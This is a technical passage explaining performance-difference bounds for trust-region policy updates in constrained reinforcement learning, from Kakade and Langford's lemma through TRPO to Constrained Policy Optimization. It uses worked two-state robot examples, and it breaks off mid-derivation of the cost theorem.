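# Performance-difference bounds on return and cost for trust-region constrained policy updates

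## Predicting the cost of a policy that has not been run

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In constrained reinforcement learning, the agent must also keep the expected total of a second quantity, called cost, under a fixed limit. The agent usually learns in rounds. In each round it acts for a while, then uses the recorded data to update its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. Each update relies on a prediction of the reward and cost of a policy that the agent has not yet run. Performance-difference bounds are inequalities that limit the error in these predictions.

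### The decision process and its cost limit

A robot that carries parcels across a warehouse floor might incur a cost of 1 for each step it spends in a forbidden zone. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017), which brought trust-region bounds to constrained learning, used the same kind of cost for simulated robots, with a cost of 1 for being in an unsafe state.

The usual model of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot stands, what it carries), a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given only the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it picks action a in state s.

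Later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives the reward at step t the weight γ^t. Achiam and colleagues set γ = 0.995 in all their experiments, so that a reward 200 steps ahead still carries 37 per cent of its face value. The return of a policy is the expected discounted sum,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the expectation runs over starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's. The cost return J_C(π) is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy with the highest J(π) among those with J_C(π) ≤ b.

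The scale of b depends on γ. A robot that never left the zone would collect 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.995. Achiam and colleagues chose a limit of 10 for two of their robots, which at this γ allows a robot to spend about 5 per cent of its discounted time in the zone.

Without constraints, some deterministic policy is best from every starting distribution (*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, 2020). With constraints, the starting distribution matters, since a robot that starts inside the zone has already used part of what the limit allows. The best policy may also have to choose actions at random. Suppose the short route crosses the zone, the long one avoids it, and the limit allows the short route half the time. Always taking the short route breaks the limit and always taking the long one wastes reward, so the best policy mixes the two. *Constrained Discounted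 Dynamic Programming* (1996) shows that with M constraints, some optimal stationary policy uses at most M actions more than a deterministic one would. Linear programming finds the optimum for small problems with known transition probabilities. The bounds matter when the policy is a neural network and the transition probabilities are unknown.

### Advantages and state visits

To predict what a change of policy will do, the agent needs to know what single actions are worth. The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s onwards under π, and Q^π(s,a) is the same quantity when the first action is a and π takes over afterwards. Their difference is the advantage,

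A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).

A positive advantage means that taking action a once in state s, and following π after that, would raise the expected return. The cost advantage A_C^π(s,a) is the same difference computed with costs, so a positive value means the action would raise the expected cost. The advantages in every state average to zero under π's own action probabilities, because V^π is the average of Q^π under those probabilities.

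The agent also needs to know how often each state comes up. The discounted state distribution

d^π(s) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s under π)

weights a visit at step t by γ^t, and the factor 1−γ makes the whole sum to 1. For the warehouse robot, J_C(π) is simply the share of d^π that falls inside the zone, divided by 1−γ. Conventions differ here. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, scaled their values by 1−γ as well, while Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, left the factor out of the state distribution. A number taken from one of these papers needs converting before it fits another's formula.

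### What the old policy's data leave out

In supervised learning, the training set is fixed before learning starts, but a reinforcement learning agent's own actions help determine what information it receives (Kakade, 2003, *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*). If the old policy π keeps the robot on the left side of the floor, the data contain almost nothing about the right side. A candidate π' that turns right more often will spend more of its time where there is little data.

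The agent can't safely measure a candidate policy's cost by running it, because the run itself could violate the limit. It has to decide whether J_C(π') ≤ b from data gathered under π. This task is known as off-policy evaluation, which Achiam and colleagues describe as challenging and set out to avoid.

An exact formula for the change does exist. Both Schulman and colleagues and Achiam and colleagues credit it to Kakade and Langford:

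J_C(π') − J_C(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C^π(s,a)], with s from d^π' and a from π'.

The advantages belong to the old policy, so the old data can supply them, at least where the robot has been. The trouble is d^π', the state distribution of a policy that has never run. The surrogate puts the old distribution in its place:

L_C(π') = 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C^π(s,a)], with s from d^π and a from π'.

The surrogate for cost is the change in cost that would follow if the robot took the new policy's actions but still visited the old policy's states. The surrogate for return, L(π'), has the same form with A^π. Both are easy to estimate because the agent knows π(a|s) and π'(a|s), so it can multiply each recorded action's advantage by the ratio π'(a|s)/π(a|s). An action that π' takes twice as often as π then counts twice. The agent cannot reweight state visits in this way because they depend on transition probabilities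 that it does not know.

### Right to first order, wrong beyond it

The surrogate averages over the states visited by π instead of those visited by the new policy, but its error is small when the new policy is close to π. If the new policy follows π with probability 1−α and π' with probability α, its expected advantage in any state is α times that of π', because π's own advantages average to zero. Its state distribution differs from d^π by an amount that also shrinks in proportion to α. The surrogate's error is the product of these two quantities, so it shrinks like α². Kakade and Langford wrote the change in return as a term proportional to α plus a remainder of order α², and noted that performance can degrade significantly at α = 1, where π' replaces π completely.

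A two-state example shows this. The robot is either outside or inside the zone, and at each step it chooses "in" or "out", which decides where it stands next. It starts outside, and γ = 0.9. The old policy chooses "in" with probability 0.1 everywhere, which gives a cost return of 0.9 and puts 9 per cent of d^π inside the zone. The new policy is the same outside the zone, but inside it chooses "in" with probability 0.1 + Δ, so the robot stays longer. The surrogate for the change in cost is 0.81Δ, and the true change is 0.81Δ/(1−0.9Δ).

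| Δ | Predicted rise in cost | True rise in cost | Policy-shift error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.089 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.162 | 0.198 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.405 | 0.736 | 0.331 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 3.837 | 3.108 |

The prediction is good for small changes, and doubling Δ from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the error by a little over four, as expected for a second-order error. At Δ = 0.9 the robot never leaves the zone once it has entered, and the surrogate predicts less than a fifth of the rise in cost. It falls short because a robot that lingers is inside the zone more often, and so has more chances to linger, while the surrogate still uses the old policy's figure of 9 per cent for how often the robot is inside. The surrogate can also overstate the rise in cost, as it would if the new policy chose "in" more often only when outside.

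First-order agreement therefore justifies a sufficiently small step, but Schulman and colleagues point out that it does not determine how large a step is safe. To find a safe step size, the agent needs a measure of how far apart two policies are.

### Total variation, KL divergence and the trust region

In each state, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, so measuring the distance between two policies requires a distance between two distributions p and q. The total variation (TV) distance is half the summed absolute difference, ½ Σ|p(a) − q(a)|. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no action in common. The KL divergence of p from q is Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)). It is also zero for identical distributions, but it has no upper limit and can change when p and q are swapped.

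When the robot is inside the zone and Δ = 0.5, the old policy chooses "in" and "out" with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, and the new policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The TV distance is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The KL divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.9), about 0.75, and that of the old from the new is about 0.55.

Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

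TV ≤ √(KL/2).

In the example, Pinsker's inequality bounds the TV distance by 0.61 using one KL value and by 0.52 using the other; the true distance is 0.5. Either direction of the KL divergence gives a valid bound because the TV distance is symmetric. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this symmetry to replace one direction with the other. Schulman and colleagues used a weaker inequality, TV² ≤ KL, which gives a bound of 0.87 from the first KL value. Achiam and colleagues used the tighter form, TV² ≤ KL/2, as does recent work on language models such as *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026).

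The bounds are most naturally derived in TV distance, but the KL divergence is more practical to constrain because it is smooth where the two policies coincide. Its value and gradient are both zero there, so a quadratic function approximates it well for small steps. An algorithm can handle that quadratic constraint even with thousands of parameters.

A trust region is the set of new policies whose KL divergence from the old one, averaged over the states in d^π, is at most a step size δ. Within it the agent picks the policy with the best surrogate. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01, which by Pinsker's inequality keeps the average TV distance below about 0.07. (The inequality survives averaging over states because the square root is concave.)

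The average KL divergence can be small even when the policy changes a lot in a few states. In the two-state example, the policies agree outside the zone and only 9 per cent of the old policy's visits fall inside it, so δ = 0.01 allows the probability of staying in the zone to rise from 0.10 to 0.26. A limit of 0.01 on the KL divergence in every state would forbid that change. Schulman and colleagues started with a limit on the worst state, but found it impractical because it imposes one constraint for every state. They used the average instead, which they called a heuristic approximation.

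### Three guarantees that are easy to confuse

Monotonic improvement means that no update lowers the return, so J(π') ≥ J(π). Schulman and colleagues proved it for an idealised procedure with exact advantages, in which the agent maximises the surrogate minus a penalty large enough to cover any policy-shift error. The old policy scores zero on that objective, so the best policy scores at least zero. The true change in return is never below the score, so the return cannot fall. The penalty that the theory requires would make the steps very small, so the practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces it with an average-KL trust region. Schulman and colleagues claim only that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement".

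The trust region itself can limit the loss from each update. The old policy is in the region and has a surrogate of zero, so the chosen policy has a predicted gain of at least zero. Its true gain may still be negative, because the prediction can be too high by up to the policy-shift error. A bound on that error for every policy in the region therefore limits the loss from one update. The next update may also cause a loss, however, and the per-update limits add up over a long run.

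The corresponding guarantee for cost is that J_C(π') is at most b plus an allowance that grows with δ, which is weaker than J_C(π') ≤ b. Suppose the two-state robot has a limit of b = 1.03 and the new policy stays in the zone with probability 0.26. This policy lies inside the trust region for δ = 0.01, and its predicted cost, 0.9 + 0.13, just meets the limit. Its true cost return is 1.05, which is over the limit even though the calculation is correct, because the guarantee permits this kind of excess.

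A lower bound on return protects the agent's performance, but limiting cost requires an upper bound. The *Constrained Policy Optimization* page in the documentation for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives a lower bound on cost instead. That bound is true, but it doesn't limit how high the cost can rise.

Published descriptions of trust-region updates often confuse a bound on the loss with a guarantee of improvement. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) says that optimisation within TRPO's average-KL region guarantees monotonic improvement. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that the update leads to improvement because the surrogate is close to the true return inside the region. This does not follow, because the return can still fall if the surrogate's error is larger than the predicted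 gain. Achiam and colleagues are also inconsistent. Their introduction presents an update that guarantees higher reward and satisfied constraints, and they later say that their method guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. The propositions they prove for the trust-region update only bound how far the return can fall and how far the cost can exceed its limit, and they assume exact quantities with no sampling error.

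All three guarantees apply to expected values. A cost return of 10 could come from a robot that incurs a cost of about 10 in every episode, or from one that incurs no cost in nine episodes out of ten and 100 in the tenth. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that at most one episode in ten reaches 100, but the average doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. Keeping every run under the limit requires a different constraint from J_C(π) ≤ b.

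## From the performance difference lemma to TRPO's bound, 2002 to 2015

The exact formula for the change in cost has a counterpart for return, known as the performance difference lemma, and the bounds that followed up to 2015 build on it. Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 that for any two policies,

J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A^π(s,a)], with s from d^π' and a from π'.

### Why the lemma is exact

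Before the robot acts in state s_t, V^π(s_t) gives its expected return from there under π. One step later the robot has collected r_t and stands in s_{t+1}, so the estimate becomes r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}). The advantage of the action is the expected difference between the two:

A^π(s_t,a_t) = E[r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t)].

Now let the robot follow π', while the value function still belongs to π. Weight the difference at step t by γ^t and add up all the steps:

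(r₀ + γV^π(s₁) − V^π(s₀)) + γ(r₁ + γV^π(s₂) − V^π(s₁)) + γ²(r₂ + γV^π(s₃) − V^π(s₂)) + …

The term γV^π(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γV^π(s₁) in the second, and the same cancellation occurs between every pair of neighbouring brackets. After T steps, the only later value left is γ^T V^π(s_T), which vanishes as T grows. The sum is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … − V^π(s₀). Its expectation is J(π') − J(π), because the rewards come from following π' and V^π averages to J(π) over the starting states. Grouping the steps by state gives the lemma, since visits to s under π' have total weight d^π'(s)/(1−γ).

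The proof uses no approximation and holds however far π' is from π. We can check the result on the two-state robot with γ = 0.9 and Δ = 0.5. In either state, "in" has a cost advantage of 0.81 and "out" has a cost advantage of −0.09. Inside the zone, the new policy moves a probability of 0.5 from "out" to "in", so its expected cost advantage there is 0.5 × (0.81 + 0.09) = 0.45. It spends 16.36 per cent of its discounted time inside, so the lemma gives a rise in cost of 0.1636 × 0.45 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.736, which equals the true rise.

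The old data don't contain that 16.36 per cent. In principle the agent could correct for this without knowing the transition probabilities, by weighting each recorded run by the product of its action ratios π'(a|s)/π(a|s). But a ratio of 1.1 at each of 200 steps multiplies to about 190 million, so a handful of runs would dominate the estimate. Kakade and Langford reject this kind of reweighting for tasks where undirected exploration takes exponentially long to reach the goal, because the weights would be exponentially large.

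If the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state, its average under d^π' is also at least zero, whatever d^π' is, so the return can't fall. Classical policy iteration relies on this. It picks the action with the largest advantage in each state, and with exact advantages it never makes the policy worse. Schulman and colleagues point out that with estimated advantages, some states will typically have a negative expected advantage. Whether the return rises then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

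### Conservative policy iteration

Policy iteration jumps to the greedy policy in a single update. When its value estimates are wrong by up to some amount in each state, the classical guarantee allows the new policy's value to fall by 2γ/(1−γ) times that amount, which is 198 times at γ = 0.99. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, goes only part of the way towards a target policy ψ, which is usually an approximately greedy one. The new policy is the mixture

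π' = (1−α)π + αψ.

At each step the agent follows ψ with probability α and π otherwise.

Until the agent has used ψ at least once, its states have exactly the distribution that they would have under π. At step t this is still the case with probability (1−α)^t. Otherwise the proof assumes nothing about where the agent is. It uses only the fact that ψ's expected advantage lies between −ε_ψ and ε_ψ, where ε_ψ is the largest absolute value over all states. Two averages of such a quantity differ by at most 2ε_ψ. The mixture's expected advantage is α times that of ψ, so the error at step t is at most

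2αε_ψ · (1 − (1−α)^t).

Summing over t with weights γ^t gives 2αε_ψ · (1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α))), which simplifies to the penalty term in Kakade and Langford's bound:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ α𝔸/(1−γ) − 2γα²ε_ψ / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))).

Here 𝔸 is the policy advantage, which is ψ's expected advantage averaged over d^π, and α𝔸/(1−γ) is the surrogate L(π'). Schulman and colleagues quote a simpler, slightly weaker version with (1−γ)² in the denominator.

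Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state example shows their bound to be tight for every α, but they leave the example out. In one such example, the robot starts in state 1, where the old policy stays put and earns nothing. The target's action earns 1 and takes the robot to state 2, which it cannot leave. In state 2 the old policy earns nothing, while the target's action earns −1 each time. The old policy never reaches state 2, so the surrogate counts the target's reward in state 1 but not its losses in state 2. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the surrogate predicts a gain of 1 and the true gain is 0.053. The penalty is 0.947, so the bound equals the true gain. With the same γ, the update lowers the return once α exceeds 1/9, although the surrogate keeps rising with α. The same algebra works for any α, γ and ε_ψ, so no smaller penalty that depends only on these three numbers can be valid for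 all tasks.

### The recommended step, in two conventions

A cautious agent picks the α that maximises the lower bound. To get a closed formula, Kakade and Langford loosen the bound further. They scale values by 1−γ, so no advantage is larger in size than the maximum reward R, and they can replace ε_ψ with R. They also replace the γ in the numerator with 1 and drop the α from the denominator. What remains is

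α/(1−γ) · (𝔸 − 2αR/(1−γ)),

a parabola in α. It peaks at α = (1−γ)𝔸/(4R), where the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/(8R).

These constants hold only for scaled values. The original inequality has the same form in either convention because all its terms scale alike, but the formulas for the step and the gain change. Ordinary advantages are larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ), so the recommended step becomes (1−γ)²𝔸/(4R) and the guaranteed gain becomes (1−γ)𝔸²/(8R). Using an ordinary advantage in the 2002 formula makes the step 100 times too large at γ = 0.99.

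Even the correct step is tiny. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, and the target has a scaled policy advantage of 0.1, a tenth of its maximum. Then α = 0.00025, so the agent takes one action in 4,000 from the target. The guaranteed gain is 0.00125, where the return can be at most 1.

Each update in Kakade and Langford's algorithm improves the return from a restart distribution μ, whereas a cost limit applies to the task's own starting states. The designer chooses μ, ideally spreading it over many states so that the agent learns about ones it would otherwise rarely visit. They say that an update can't in general improve both the return from μ and the return from the task's start. They use the lemma again to bound the task's return, but only for the final policy. If no target has a policy advantage above some κ, the final policy falls short of the optimum by at most κ/(1−γ) times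 a mismatch factor. This factor is the largest ratio, over states, of the optimal policy's visits from the task's start to the final policy's visits from μ. Setting μ equal to the task's starting distribution makes the per-update guarantee apply to J itself, but the mismatch factor can then become very large.

### Beyond mixtures: Safe Policy Iteration

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their action probabilities, so an agent that mixes has to keep every earlier network and draw one at random at each step. Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues (2013), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, bounded the change in return for policies that need not be mixtures. Write α now for the largest TV distance between π and π' in any state, and f(s) for the new policy's expected advantage in state s. Their bound is

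J(π') − J(π) ≥ L(π') − 2γα/(1−γ)² · (max f − min f)/2.

The proof first bounds x, the summed absolute difference between the state distributions d^π' and d^π. Part of the difference at each step carries over from the step before, and the discount shrinks this part to at most γx. The rest arises because the two policies act differently in the same state, and it adds at most 2γα. So x ≤ γx + 2γα, which gives x ≤ 2γα/(1−γ).

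The half-spread arises because adding a constant to f leaves the surrogate's error unchanged. That error is the sum over states of (d^π'(s) − d^π(s)) · f(s), divided by 1−γ, and the differences sum to zero because both distributions sum to 1. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest values of f makes its largest absolute value equal to half the spread. The half-spread is never more than the largest absolute value of the original f, and it is at most half that value if f has the same sign in every state.

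For mixtures, the bound can guarantee a much larger gain than the 2002 result. Let D be the summed absolute difference between ψ and π in the worst state, and S the spread of ψ's expected advantage. Maximising the bound over α guarantees a gain of 𝔸²/(2γDS), as long as the best α is at most 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, D can't exceed 2 and S can't exceed 2/(1−γ). At those maximums the gain is (1−γ)𝔸²/(8γ), which matches the 2002 figure except for the γ that Kakade and Langford rounded up to 1. If D is 0.5 and S is a tenth of its maximum, both the step and the guaranteed gain are 40 times larger. If the best α exceeds 1, the agent can switch completely to the target, which the 2002 step size never allows. Pirotta and colleagues also proposed a variant with a separate mixing weight for each state, which leaves the policy unchanged wherever the target looks worse.

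Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in a journal paper also titled *Safe Policy Iteration*, noticed that the greedy policy may no longer be the best target. It has the largest policy advantage, but a target closer to π can have a better guarantee because its D is smaller. They also replaced the distance in the worst state with the average distance over d^π, as the 2017 cost bound does.

Metelli and colleagues describe their bounds as tighter than Kakade and Langford's. This is true of the simplified 2002 bound, which gives the recommended step, but not of the original 2002 bound. In the example with no way back, the 2013 and 2021 penalties are both 1.8, while the original 2002 penalty is 0.947, which is exact. The same example undercuts Metelli and colleagues' inference that their bound is tight because the 2002 bound is.

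The more general bound did not settle the matter for neural networks either. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) notes that neither conservative nor safe policy iteration yet has a version that guarantees improvement at each step with function approximation, meaning learned value estimates such as a network's.

### TRPO's theorem by coupling

Schulman and colleagues extended the 2002 counting argument to general policies. In the original argument, a coin toss decided which policy would act. Two arbitrary policies have no such coin toss, so the proof constructs one by coupling them, which means making both draw their actions from the same random numbers.

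When the robot is inside the zone and Δ = 0.5, the old policy chooses "in" with probability 0.1 and the new one with probability 0.6. Both policies can choose their actions using the same number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Below 0.1 both choose "in", above 0.6 both choose "out", and in between they disagree. Each policy keeps its own action probabilities, and they disagree with probability 0.5, which is their TV distance. In general, if two distributions have TV distance α, there is a coupling under which their samples differ with probability α.

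Let α again be the largest TV distance in any state. Suppose both policies run from the same start with the same random numbers, including those that determine the environment's response. At each step they disagree with probability at most α, so they have agreed at every step before t with probability at least (1−α)^t. As long as they have agreed, they are in the same state and the surrogate has no error.

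After a disagreement they may be anywhere, and the expected advantage f at their two locations can differ by up to twice its largest absolute value. But f itself is small when the policies are close. The old policy's advantages average to zero under its own actions, so subtracting that average changes nothing:

f(s) = E[A^π(s,a') − A^π(s,a)],

where a' and a are the coupled actions of π' and π. The difference is zero whenever the actions agree. They disagree with probability at most α, so |f(s)| ≤ 2αA_max, where A_max is the largest absolute advantage over all states and actions. The error at step t is therefore at most

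4αA_max · (1 − (1−α)^t).

This is the expression from the 2002 proof with 2A_max in place of ε_ψ, and the same sum over t gives 4γα²A_max / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−α))). Replacing 1−γ(1−α) with the smaller 1−γ produces the published theorem:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L(π') − 4γα²A_max/(1−γ)².

Schulman and colleagues write ε for A_max, which can be confusing because ε in the 2002 bound is the maximum over states of the expected advantage. The expected advantage is an average over actions, so it is often much smaller than A_max.

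The coupling also explains why α is squared in the bound. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first time the two policies choose different actions, and misses only the effect of later disagreements. An error therefore requires at least two disagreements, and the probability of that scales as α².

A second proof in the same paper uses matrices. Let P and P' be the state-to-state transition matrices under π and π', with M = P' − P, and let G = (I − γP)⁻¹, which adds up discounted visits over all future steps. The corresponding matrix for π' satisfies

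G' = G + γGMG + γ²GMGMG'.

The term with one M gives the surrogate, and the term with two Ms gives the policy-shift error. Each M contributes a factor of 2α, and bounding the remaining factors gives the same penalty.

### The penalties compared

The lingering robot's policy update is a mixture as well as a general update, so all three bounds apply to it. The target policy behaves like π outside the zone and always chooses "in" inside it, and the mixing weight is Δ/0.9. If the robot receives a reward of −1 for each step in the zone, its return is minus its cost return, and the policy-shift errors have the same size as before.

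| Δ | Policy-shift error | 2002 penalty | 2013 penalty | 2015 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.92 |
| 0.2 | 0.036 | 2.40 | 3.24 | 11.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.331 | 7.50 | 20.25 | 72.90 |
| 0.9 | 3.108 | 14.58 | 65.61 | 236.20 |

The robot starts outside and its cost return can't exceed 9, so no update can lower its return by more than 8.1. The 2015 penalty already exceeds 8.1 at Δ = 0.2.

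Part of the slack comes from the last steps of the 2015 proof. If the proof did not replace f by 2αA_max or simplify the denominator at the end, the penalty at Δ = 0.1 would be 0.85. The rest arises because the coupling proof treats every separation of two coupled runs as permanent. In this task, the robot's next location depends only on its last action, so separated runs come back together as soon as they choose the same action again. Separation is permanent in the example with no way back, where the 2002 penalty was exact.

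### From total variation to a return that never falls

To get a penalty in KL divergence, Schulman and colleagues use TV² ≤ KL in each state:

J(π') − J(π) ≥ L(π') − C · KL_max, with C = 4γA_max/(1−γ)²,

where KL_max is the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state. Pinsker's inequality would have halved C. Metelli and colleagues make the opposite slip when they add a KL version to their own bound. They apply Pinsker's limit for the TV distance to the summed absolute difference, which is twice as large. At Δ = 0.5 their formula would cap the difference inside the zone at 0.61 or less, when it is actually 1.

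Schulman and colleagues' idealised algorithm maximises the right-hand side at every update, which is why its return never falls:

J(π₀) ≤ J(π₁) ≤ J(π₂) ≤ …

This is a minorisation-maximisation method, like the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Such methods construct a function that never exceeds the true objective and equals it at the current point, then increase that function instead. Near the old policy, the surrogate changes in proportion to the step size, while the KL penalty grows with the square of the step size. So if changing the policy's parameters in some direction raises the surrogate to first order, a small enough step in that direction is certain to raise the return.

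How small is small enough? The bound on f limits the surrogate as well: L(π') is at most 2αA_max/(1−γ). It can exceed the TV penalty only if

α < (1−γ)/(2γ),

whatever the size of the advantages. At γ = 0.99, which Schulman and colleagues used in their experiments, this is about 0.005. The theorem can therefore certify an improvement only if the two policies would disagree on fewer than about one action in 198, in every state. In the KL version, KL_max has to stay below about 0.0000255.

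*Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) still uses the theorem as the starting lemma for training language-model agents. It concludes that raising the surrogate guarantees improvement as long as the deviation between policies stays controlled. That guarantee holds only when the surrogate rises by more than the penalty, which at common discount factors requires far smaller steps than practical algorithms take.

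### What the practical algorithm changed

TRPO departs from the idealised algorithm in several places, and the 2015 theorem survives some of these changes better than others.

TRPO replaced the penalty with a constraint, partly because Schulman and colleagues found it hard to robustly choose a penalty coefficient smaller than C. If the limit δ applied to KL_max, the theorem would still cap the loss from one update at Cδ. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Cδ is 396 times A_max. For rewards between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed 100, so this cap is informative only if every advantage is smaller than about 0.25. An update that used the whole trust region would have a KL divergence about 390 times the largest at which the theorem can certify any improvement.

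The case for the constraint is empirical. Schulman and colleagues compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which differs mainly in using a fixed penalty coefficient. They ran each algorithm five times on four simulated tasks: swimming, hopping, walking and balancing a pole on a cart. For the natural gradient, they tried a range of step sizes and kept the best. The natural gradient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards, while TRPO solved all four. This is decent evidence that a fixed δ is easier to work with than a fixed penalty, though it doesn't show that the return rises at every update.

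TRPO also approximates the maximisation. It treats the surrogate as linear and the KL divergence as quadratic, solves for a direction, and takes the longest step that the quadratic allows. It then shortens the step until the surrogate, computed without the linear approximation, has improved and the actual KL divergence is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy. The theorem holds for any pair of policies, however the agent found the new one, so in principle a crude search does not invalidate the bound as long as the surrogate and the divergence are correct for the final policy.

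In practice the advantages are not exact, because TRPO estimates them from samples. The simplest scheme runs the old policy and adds up the discounted rewards that follow each action. Another scheme, called vine, returns to selected states and tries several actions from each. This gives much less noisy estimates but needs a simulator that can reset to any state. The swimmer used 50,000 simulated steps per update, and the hopper and walker used a million each. The theorem assumes exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues leave out estimation error for simplicity and say that Kakade and Langford's treatment of it would carry over. A_max is a separate problem, because it is a maximum over all states and actions, including ones the robot has never tried.

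The theorem also doesn't cover the switch from the maximum KL divergence to the average. The 2015 penalty depends on the worst state, so limiting the average puts no useful limit on the penalty. Schulman and colleagues compared the two versions only on the cart-pole task, with a six-parameter policy, because the maximum was intractable on the other tasks. The version with the maximum learned somewhat more slowly, and they concluded that the average has a similar effect, though one small task is weak evidence for this.

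*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) replaced the maximum divergence in the penalty with an average divergence and used this to bound the loss from a single TRPO update. This provided a proof for the average-KL trust region, though Achiam and colleagues still described it as heuristically motivated in 2017. The 2017 bound for costs uses the same replacement.

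## The bound for costs and the worst-case violation per update, 2017

Theorem 1 of Achiam and colleagues averages the policy change over the states the old policy visits, as TRPO's trust region does. It bounds the true change in return or cost from above and below, so one proof covers both. Achiam and colleagues credit Peter Chen with independently deriving an equivalent bound at the same time.

### An identity with a free function

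In the proof of the performance difference lemma, the values V^π(s₁), V^π(s₂) and so on cancelled between neighbouring steps. The same cancellation happens with any bounded function of the state, even one that predicts the return badly. Let f be such a function. (In the previous section f stood for an expected advantage; here it is free.) Its one-step error is

u(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + γf(s') − f(s),

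where s' is the next state. For every policy π,

J(π) = E[f(s₀)] + 1/(1−γ) · E[u(s,a,s')], with s from d^π and a from π.

For the two-state robot under its old policy, with costs in place of rewards, the true expected costs are 0.9 from outside the zone and 1.9 from inside. If f is 0 outside and 10 inside, which is badly wrong, the expected one-step error is 0.9 outside and −8.1 inside. The robot spends 91 per cent of discounted time outside and 9 per cent inside, so the weighted average error is 0.09. Dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives 0.9, the correct cost return.

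The identity also explains why reward shaping, the practice of adding γf(s') − f(s) to the reward to speed up learning, can't change which policy is best. The added term shifts every policy's return by the same constant.

The proof of Theorem 1 writes the identity once for π' and once for π, and subtracts. Both policies face the same starting states, so the terms in f(s₀) drop out:

J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · (E[u] under π' − E[u] under π).

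### Where the maximum over states comes from

The agent can estimate the second expectation from its data, but the first uses the unknown d^π'. Let g(s) be the expected one-step error in state s when π' chooses the action. The first expectation is the sum of d^π'(s)·g(s) over states, which splits into two parts:

Σ d^π'(s)g(s) = Σ d^π(s)g(s) + Σ (d^π'(s) − d^π(s))g(s).

The old data can supply the first part through action ratios. Subtracting the expectation under π leaves a general form of the surrogate,

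L_f(π') = 1/(1−γ) · E[(π'(a|s)/π(a|s) − 1) · u(s,a,s')], with s from d^π and a from π.

The remaining part, divided by 1−γ, is the policy-shift error. Achiam and colleagues bound it with Hölder's inequality, which limits a sum of products by a norm of one factor times a matching norm of the other. They choose the pair for which the inequality is easiest to see. Each term is at most |d^π'(s) − d^π(s)| times the largest |g| in any state, so the whole sum is at most

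ε_f · Σ |d^π'(s) − d^π(s)|, where ε_f = max |g(s)|.

This step puts a maximum over all states into the bound. Hölder's inequality allows many other norm pairs, and Achiam and colleagues suggest that some may lead to new and useful bounds.

### How far the state visits can move

What remains is to bound the summed difference between the two state distributions, which is the job of Lemma 3. A discounted state distribution consists of a share 1−γ from the starting states and a share γ that has just moved on from some other state. With μ for the starting distribution and P for the state-to-state transition matrix under π,

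d^π = (1−γ)μ + γP d^π.

The same equation holds for π' with its own matrix P'. Subtracting one from the other gives

d^π' − d^π = γP'(d^π' − d^π) + γ(P' − P)d^π.

Pirotta and colleagues used the same recursion in 2013, but they took the TV distance in the worst state, whereas Lemma 3 takes an average. The first term on the right is the existing difference, carried forward and multiplied by γ. The second term is the new difference. In state s, the two policies' action probabilities differ by a total of 2·TV(s), where TV(s) is the TV distance between the policies in that state. Averaged over d^π, the new difference is therefore at most 2γ·E[TV(s)].

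Writing x for the summed absolute difference, we have x ≤ γx + 2γ·E[TV(s)], and therefore

Σ |d^π'(s) − d^π(s)| ≤ 2γ/(1−γ) · E[TV(s)], with s from d^π.

Achiam and colleagues reach the same result by using a matrix inverse to solve the equation for the difference. Grouping the terms the other way, with P in the first term and d^π' in the second, would give an equally valid bound. However, that bound averages over d^π', so an agent with no data from the new policy cannot use it.

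For the robot with Δ = 0.5, the TV distance is 0.5 inside the zone and zero outside, so its average is 0.045. Lemma 3 then bounds the summed difference between the distributions by 0.81, while the true value is 0.147. The worst-state version gives a bound of 9, which is uninformative because the summed difference between any two distributions is at most 2.

### One theorem for returns and costs

Combining the two steps gives Theorem 1. For any two policies and any f,

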